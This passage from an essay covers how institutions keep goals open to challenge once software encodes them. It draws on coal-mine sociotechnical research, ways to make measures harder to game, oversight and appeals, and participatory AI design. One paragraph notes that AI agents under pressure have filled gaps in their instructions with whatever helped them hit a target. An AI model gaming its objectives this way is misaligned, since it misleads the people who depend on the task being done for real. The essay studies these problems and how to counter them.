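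Shared blind spots are a particular problem for checking. Suppose each of five reviewers misses a certain kind of unfairness 20% of the time. All five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases if their mistakes are independent, but once in five cases if they are copies with exactly the same blind spot. Törnberg therefore recommends reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. Even those may have learned from similar data, so a hospital would need to test whether they make different mistakes.

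An experiment could separate the effect of roles from the effect of different models. Researchers could give the sepsis task to single-model and mixed-model teams, with and without a safety lead, and then add pressure to cut costs. If single-model teams with a safety lead kept catching cases under that pressure, a clear role might be enough. If only the mixed-model teams kept catching them, hospitals would have reason to keep reviewers who differ in more than their instructions.

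## How can goals stay open to challenge once software encodes them?

A safety lead can defend an objective a team already has, but somebody must also be able to question the list of objectives, because needs change and whoever wrote the software will have missed something. This is part of contestability, the ability of affected people or staff to challenge a decision and the goal behind it. Researchers studying industrial machinery in the 1950s faced a similar problem, since a new machine could also fix in place somebody's idea of how to work.

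### Lessons from a coal mine

In 1951 Eric Trist, a psychologist at London's Tavistock Institute, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, described what happened when British coal mines mechanised. Under the older method, small groups of miners who had chosen one another did the whole job and set their own pace. The new "longwall" method used mechanical cutters and conveyors on a much longer coalface. Managers split the work between three shifts. One cut the coal, another moved the conveyor and a third loaded the coal. No group was responsible for the whole cycle, and each shift had to cope with whatever the last had left undone. Trist and Bamforth found mistrust between shifts, absence and low output.

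The machinery didn't require this arrangement. Some miners used similar equipment in groups that shared their pay and picked up the work wherever the previous shift had stopped. Trist and other colleagues later compared two coalfaces in Durham. The one with shared work produced 95% of its estimated potential, compared with 78% for the one with divided work, and its miners missed 8% of shifts instead of 20%. Two coalfaces are a very small sample, but they suggest managers can choose how to organise work around a machine. Designing technology and work together became known as sociotechnical design.

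Albert Cherns, a British social scientist, turned this research into a list of principles in 1976. These bear most directly on keeping goals open:

- Designers should specify what is essential and no more. They may need to say exactly what a team must achieve, but rarely how.
- People should deal with problems as close as possible to where they arise.
- A design is never finished. Using it reveals problems and changes the work, so redesign begins at once.

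A hospital that followed these principles might specify in its bed software how many beds it needs and which patients must not be moved, and leave the other choices to nurses. It would also expect to change those instructions.

Herrmann's *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (2024) checks socio-technical principles against 18 papers on AI guidelines and finds that many of them also suit AI. Herrmann recommends having few strict rules, redesigning systems continually, and letting staff decide when in a task to use AI. Under both approaches, people should understand what a system is doing, but Herrmann adds that colleagues should help to explain it, since a nurse who doesn't understand a score may learn more from an analyst than from a screen. Socio-technical design, however, concentrated on the people doing the work and paid too little attention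 to fairness for people outside, such as patients.

Herrmann's comparison doesn't test whether the principles work with AI. The older principles had some empirical support from 306 problems in 13 cases, but only one of those cases involved problems with AI.

Specifying little also leaves gaps in the instructions. Miners could fill these with knowledge of the pit and concern for one another's safety, but AI agents under pressure have often filled them with whatever helped them reach the target. An AI agent may therefore need a fuller statement of objectives and limits than a team of miners did, even if it is equally free to choose its methods.

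Leaving a goal open on purpose is different from failing to state it, because nobody can easily challenge an unstated goal. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 language-technology papers about making AI behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators labelled each paper's goal for the AI, and the most common label was "underspecified". They worked from titles and abstracts, so the goals may be clearer in some of the full papers.

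### Measures that are harder to game

Even a clearly stated goal can give way to its proxy. Manheim suggests several ways to make a measure harder to exploit, each with a cost:

| Method | Why gaming becomes harder | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Use several different measures | A trick that raises one may not raise the others | Staff may not know what to concentrate on |
| Keep the measure secret | Staff can't aim at what they don't know | They may work it out, or think it unfair |
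| Choose measures or weights at random | A trick pays off only some of the time | Rewards depend partly on luck |
| Fix the criteria afterwards | Evaluators can drop a measure that somebody has gamed | Evaluators may choose criteria that suit their friends |
| Set a standard instead of rewarding the highest score | Pushing beyond the standard earns nothing | Staff may stop improving once they reach it |

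Choosing at random which measure to reward can favour broad improvements over narrow ones. Suppose a hospital can spend £30,000 on a trick that improves only its recorded waiting times and earns a £50,000 bonus. If the ministry instead bases the bonus on one of four measures, chosen at random after the year ends, the trick earns £12,500 on average, less than it costs. Better staffing that costs £30,000 and improves all four measures still earns the full £50,000.

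English hospitals knew in advance which weeks the government would measure emergency waits, so they could bring in extra staff for just those weeks. If officials had chosen the weeks afterwards, the hospitals would have had to keep up the effort all year to get the same result.

Adding measures helps less when people can game all of them in the same way. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects won't stop cheating and takes up more lesson time. Limits can also backfire. After a rule capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule staff as close to the cap as possible.

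The main objection to keeping criteria secret or setting them afterwards is that it is unfair. A patient can't challenge a score without knowing what it measures, so these methods are better suited to judging hospitals or testing AI agents than to deciding who gets treatment. Manheim proposes a compromise for criteria set afterwards. The institution publishes every possible measure in advance, and an uninvolved third party later drops some or sets their weights.

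Manheim supports these ideas with reasoning and examples, not trials. The best experimental evidence is for using several measures, which reduced surrogation in Choi and colleagues' experiments.

### Reviewing the goal and stopping the software

Better measures still need checking as conditions change. Manheim recommends that institutions introducing a measure set a date to review it and name events that would trigger an earlier review. A company that rewards sales might watch for a fall in repeat business, which could mean its salespeople have become too pushy.

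A review of the measure may not reach the goal behind it. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2025), in *Rethinking Optimization*, give the example of a company that assigns employees time slots at the water cooler. Queues get shorter, but colleagues stop chatting there and may work together less well. Leaving out benefits to others, the company could account for this by minimising

total cost = cost of waiting + γ × harm from lost conversation

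where γ (gamma) is the weight it gives to the harm. Suppose time slots reduce the cost of waiting from 6 to 2 but cause harm of 5. With γ at zero, slots look better, at 2 against 6. Once γ rises above 0.8, the company should drop them.

Nokhiz and colleagues propose separate layers of control to make such corrections. The supervisory layer is for monitoring results and adjusting the system, and the strategic layer is for considering long-term aims and competing priorities. In the water-cooler case, supervisors might raise γ, and strategists might ask whether shorter queues were worth pursuing at all. The proposal is theoretical, and it still depends on someone noticing that people have stopped talking.

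The transplant network found and fixed an error involving blood type O in the lung-allocation score, which shows that review can work. But that error was in how to pursue an agreed goal. Agreeing on how much efficiency should count was much harder.

A review also needs someone with the power to act on it. Mathematicians have worked out rules for when to stop optimising a proxy, but these rules only help if the person applying them can halt the software. Herrmann warns that stopping an automated process completely can be dangerous if some of the people involved don't know it has stopped. If a doctor switches off the bed software, for example, the night staff may assume it is still arranging transfers. Herrmann prefers temporary, limited interruptions that are easy to reverse. A hospital could pause automated transfers from one ward and tell a named manager to arrange them by hand.

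The main objection to regular review is that managers who are missing a target will ask to change it. Constant changes can also prevent progress, as they did in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation. Fixing review dates in advance gives managers fewer chances to escape a bad result by changing the target. The institution can also keep reporting the old measure for a while, so everyone can see whether a new goal hides a failure.

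### Discretion and appeal

Reviews happen occasionally, but caseworkers see problems every day. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that teachers, police officers and welfare workers partly make policy themselves, because no rule covers every case and they never have enough time. Caseworkers can use this discretion to bring back an objective that the software lacks, though tired staff can also use it to take shortcuts that nobody sees.

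Many governments rely on human discretion to make algorithms safe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green's survey of 41 policies that call for such oversight, concludes that people generally can't do what the policies expect. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to automated systems. The policies also give agencies "a false sense of security" and a way to avoid blame for flawed software.

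Oversight does sometimes work. In a 2020 paper, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a county in Pennsylvania where staff used a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores, and the paper reported that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases. The staff had other information about each family, which may have helped them notice the errors. The study covered only one tool in one agency, and noticing a faulty score is easier than noticing that every score leaves out the same objective.

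Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. The hospital could test its oversight in a trial by giving staff some deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they corrected. It would also have to give staff enough time to check the scores because, as Herrmann notes, supervising AI takes effort and can itself cause stress.

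Appeals let affected people object when staff don't, but most appeals concern a single result. A patient who loses a place on a care scheme can argue that the hospital recorded an illness wrongly, while the real problem may be that the score predicts cost instead of need. The hospital could review the goal whenever several successful appeals point to the same omission.

Appeals are an uneven source of evidence, though, because some people find it much easier to complain than others. Suppose software wrongly refuses 100 patients in each of two groups. If 40 people appeal in one group and 10 in the other, and half the appeals in each group succeed, the hospital corrects 20 errors in one group and 5 in the other. Anyone who counted only successful appeals would think the first group had suffered four times as much harm. Independent checks on a random sample of refusals would show that the harm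 was equal.

### Voting on where food should go

An institution can ask people to help set a goal instead of waiting for them to object to it. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) tried this with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity. Its dispatchers match surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries, and volunteers deliver it. On a busy day one dispatcher might handle over 100 donations. About 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations, largely because dispatchers chose whatever was convenient.

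The charity wanted to send food where need was greatest without making volunteers drive too far. Over a year, 23 people took part, including charity staff, donors, volunteers and staff from recipient organisations. The process worked as follows:

1. Each participant chose between pairs of imaginary recipients that differed in eight factors, such as travel time, local poverty and the date of the last donation.
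2. The researchers fitted a model that gave each factor a weight, so that the model's choices resembled that person's.
3. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. The 15 who finished the whole process then picked the version that represented them better, and 10 picked the fitted model.
4. For each new donation, every person's model would rank all the eligible recipients.
5. The software would combine the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives a recipient more points the higher each model ranks it.
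6. A dispatcher would see the twelve highest-scoring recipients, with an explanation, and make the final choice.

Nearly all participants thought that some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they suggested giving the charity's staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. An invented case with three recipients illustrates the effect of this weighting. Each vote gives 2 points to first place, 1 to second and 0 to third.

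| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 46 | Nearby pantry | School club | Distant shelter |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | Distant shelter | Nearby pantry | School club |
| Volunteers | 19 | Distant shelter | Nearby pantry | School club |
| Donors | 11 | Distant shelter | Nearby pantry | School club |

The pantry gets 146 points and the shelter 108, even though three of the four groups put the shelter first. If each group had equal votes, the shelter would win 150 to 125.

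*WeBuildAI* reports how the finished system would have handled 1,760 donations that the charity had already allocated:

| | Dispatchers | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (0 = equal shares, 100 = one gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Typical poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
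| Typical journey | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Food went to poorer areas and journeys got slightly shorter, so the charity could have done better on both objectives. This was possible because the software considered every eligible recipient, while the dispatchers tended to remember places they had used recently and had not been carefully trading one objective against the other.

The results don't show how much of the improvement came from participation. Choosing recipients at random would have spread the food even more equally, with an inequality score of 32, and a program that staff designed alone might have matched the new system. The test also used past records, so it couldn't show whether volunteers would accept the journeys or dispatchers would follow the advice.

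Participation exposed disagreements that the charity's broad mission had hidden. Staff found that they disagreed about whether to favour medium-sized or large recipients. Staff had also assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys, but some volunteers cared just as much about need. Participants generally trusted the process, though one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave to poverty.

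How people were asked about their values affected their answers. One manager's written rules favoured poorer areas, but her choices between pairs gave more weight to travel time, because the pairs reminded her of day-to-day operations. She kept the model based on her choices, though either model could fairly be said to represent her. An institution that asks people about their values only once, in one way, may therefore get a misleading answer.

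The people who ate the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explain that they usually knew little about how the food reached them and that the charity had no contact details for them. Staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white.

### Many answers or shared authority?

Participants in Pittsburgh could decide how much each factor counted, but the researchers had chosen the factors, using earlier interviews and the available data. In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that this difference is easy to overlook. An AI system has plural outputs if it can give several answers or reflect several groups' preferences. People have plural authority if they can also influence its categories, what counts as evidence, how it combines disagreements, and when it must be revised.

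Suppose a hospital's software can produce three rankings of patients, based on the priorities of doctors, patients and managers. If all three rankings use past spending to measure need, no group can correct that mistake by changing its priorities, so the groups need authority over how the software defines need.

Mushkani draws on a project to generate images of inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images, and in many comparisons they expressed no preference. But the training method required a winner and a loser, so it could make little use of answers such as "both are good in different ways". Although participants had helped choose the criteria, some of their disagreement was lost when the researchers turned the comparisons into training data.

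Participants may only be able to give advice, or they may have the power to pause a release, appeal to a named person who must reply, or block a decision until a formal review has finished. Mushkani recommends recording which of these powers people have instead of just noting that a workshop took place. The recommendation is based on eleven interviews and three of Mushkani's own projects, and nobody has yet shown that following it improves decisions.

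LaCroix (2026) uses economics to reach a similar view in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. An AI system can fail because its objective is wrong, because people can't see what it is doing, or because it serves some people at others' expense. Fixing one problem may leave the others unsolved. In predictive policing, for example, the communities most affected by a biased model usually have the least power to correct it. LaCroix concludes that institutions must keep asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs.

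Sharing authority takes time, and *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without visible results can tire people out. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that projects called participatory vary widely and share no set of principles, so the label alone is little evidence of who has power. Paying participants, limiting what each meeting has to decide and requiring officials to reply would make participation more worthwhile.

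### Aligning institutions and AI together

Even a system that its users helped design operates within a company or agency that has its own goals. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still cause harm, because the operator's goals may conflict with other people's. They propose aligning AI systems and institutions with people's values at the same time.

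The main example is a social media user who wants meaningful connection. The recommendation software treats this as engagement, the company counts daily users, and investors look at quarterly revenue. Each step loses some of what the user wanted. A change to the software alone may not last, because the company will still need to increase its revenue.

Edelman and colleagues think part of the problem is how institutions represent values. A record of someone's choices doesn't distinguish what they care about from habit or addiction. Written principles can be so loose that an AI system told to "be helpful", for instance, might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers. Edelman and colleagues recommend "thick models of value", which record why a value matters, how it relates to other values and where it applies.

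In one existing method, researchers asked Americans how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. An AI interviewer encouraged people to move from slogans to what they would consider when making the choice. Some who began by quoting the Bible later mentioned the chance to talk to trusted mentors. Participants then judged which values were wiser in a given situation, and the researchers used these judgements to build a map of the values. In a representative sample, 89% considered the process and result fair, even if their own value did not win.

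The evidence about how people saw the process is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a company would behave differently. Whoever designs the interview also decides what counts as a value rather than a slogan, so others need to be able to challenge that person too.

The proposals for institutions are more ambitious. An AI intermediary might bargain on behalf of thousands of customers and pay a fitness company according to how well its members' lives were going by their own standards. This would give the company a reason to care about more than subscriptions. But its pay would depend on a measure of well-being, and Campbell's law predicts that the company would try to distort that measure. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among their open questions and describe their approach as "still mostly theoretical".

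### Do open goals hide bad decisions?

The most serious worry about all these practices is that the people in charge can interpret an open goal however they like. Manheim notes that managers who can apply measures selectively may use them to justify decisions they made for other reasons. The Pittsburgh dispatchers had a broad mission and plenty of discretion, and most of the food went to a fifth of the recipients. Insiders can also capture a formal process because they have more time for meetings and know the system better, and in Pittsburgh the participants themselves gave the staff nearly half the votes. If goals change or staff make exceptions, two people with the same needs may also get different treatment.

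But a goal can be precise and still open to challenge. A hospital can publish the exact weights it uses today, the date of the next review and the way to propose a change. Mushkani calls this kind of arrangement "provisional consensus". The institution acts on its decision, but it also gives its reasons, records objections and says how people can reopen the question. This would also make it harder for a manager to claim after a failure that the goal had been something else.

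Capture is harder to prevent. Reserving places for patients helps only if those patients have real power, such as the right to pause a change until someone has answered their objection. But a well-organised group can take over that power too. Publishing the votes and testing the result under different vote shares, as in the example of the pantry and the shelter, would at least show when one group had decided the outcome.

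Some limits should also be much harder to reopen than others. Mushkani would not let a public-space project adopt a definition of safety that treated the presence of marginalised people as a danger, even if most participants wanted it. A hospital could let people debate how much weight to give teaching while keeping a firm rule against racial discrimination.

If staff have to record a reason when they overrule the software, auditors can look for unequal treatment by comparing how often staff do so for different groups. Changes to the weights over time are harder to handle fairly, since a patient whom the hospital refused under January's weights might have qualified under June's. This is easier to correct with software than with paper files, because the hospital can run the earlier refusals through the new rule and contact anyone who would now qualify, as long as the treatment can still help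 them.
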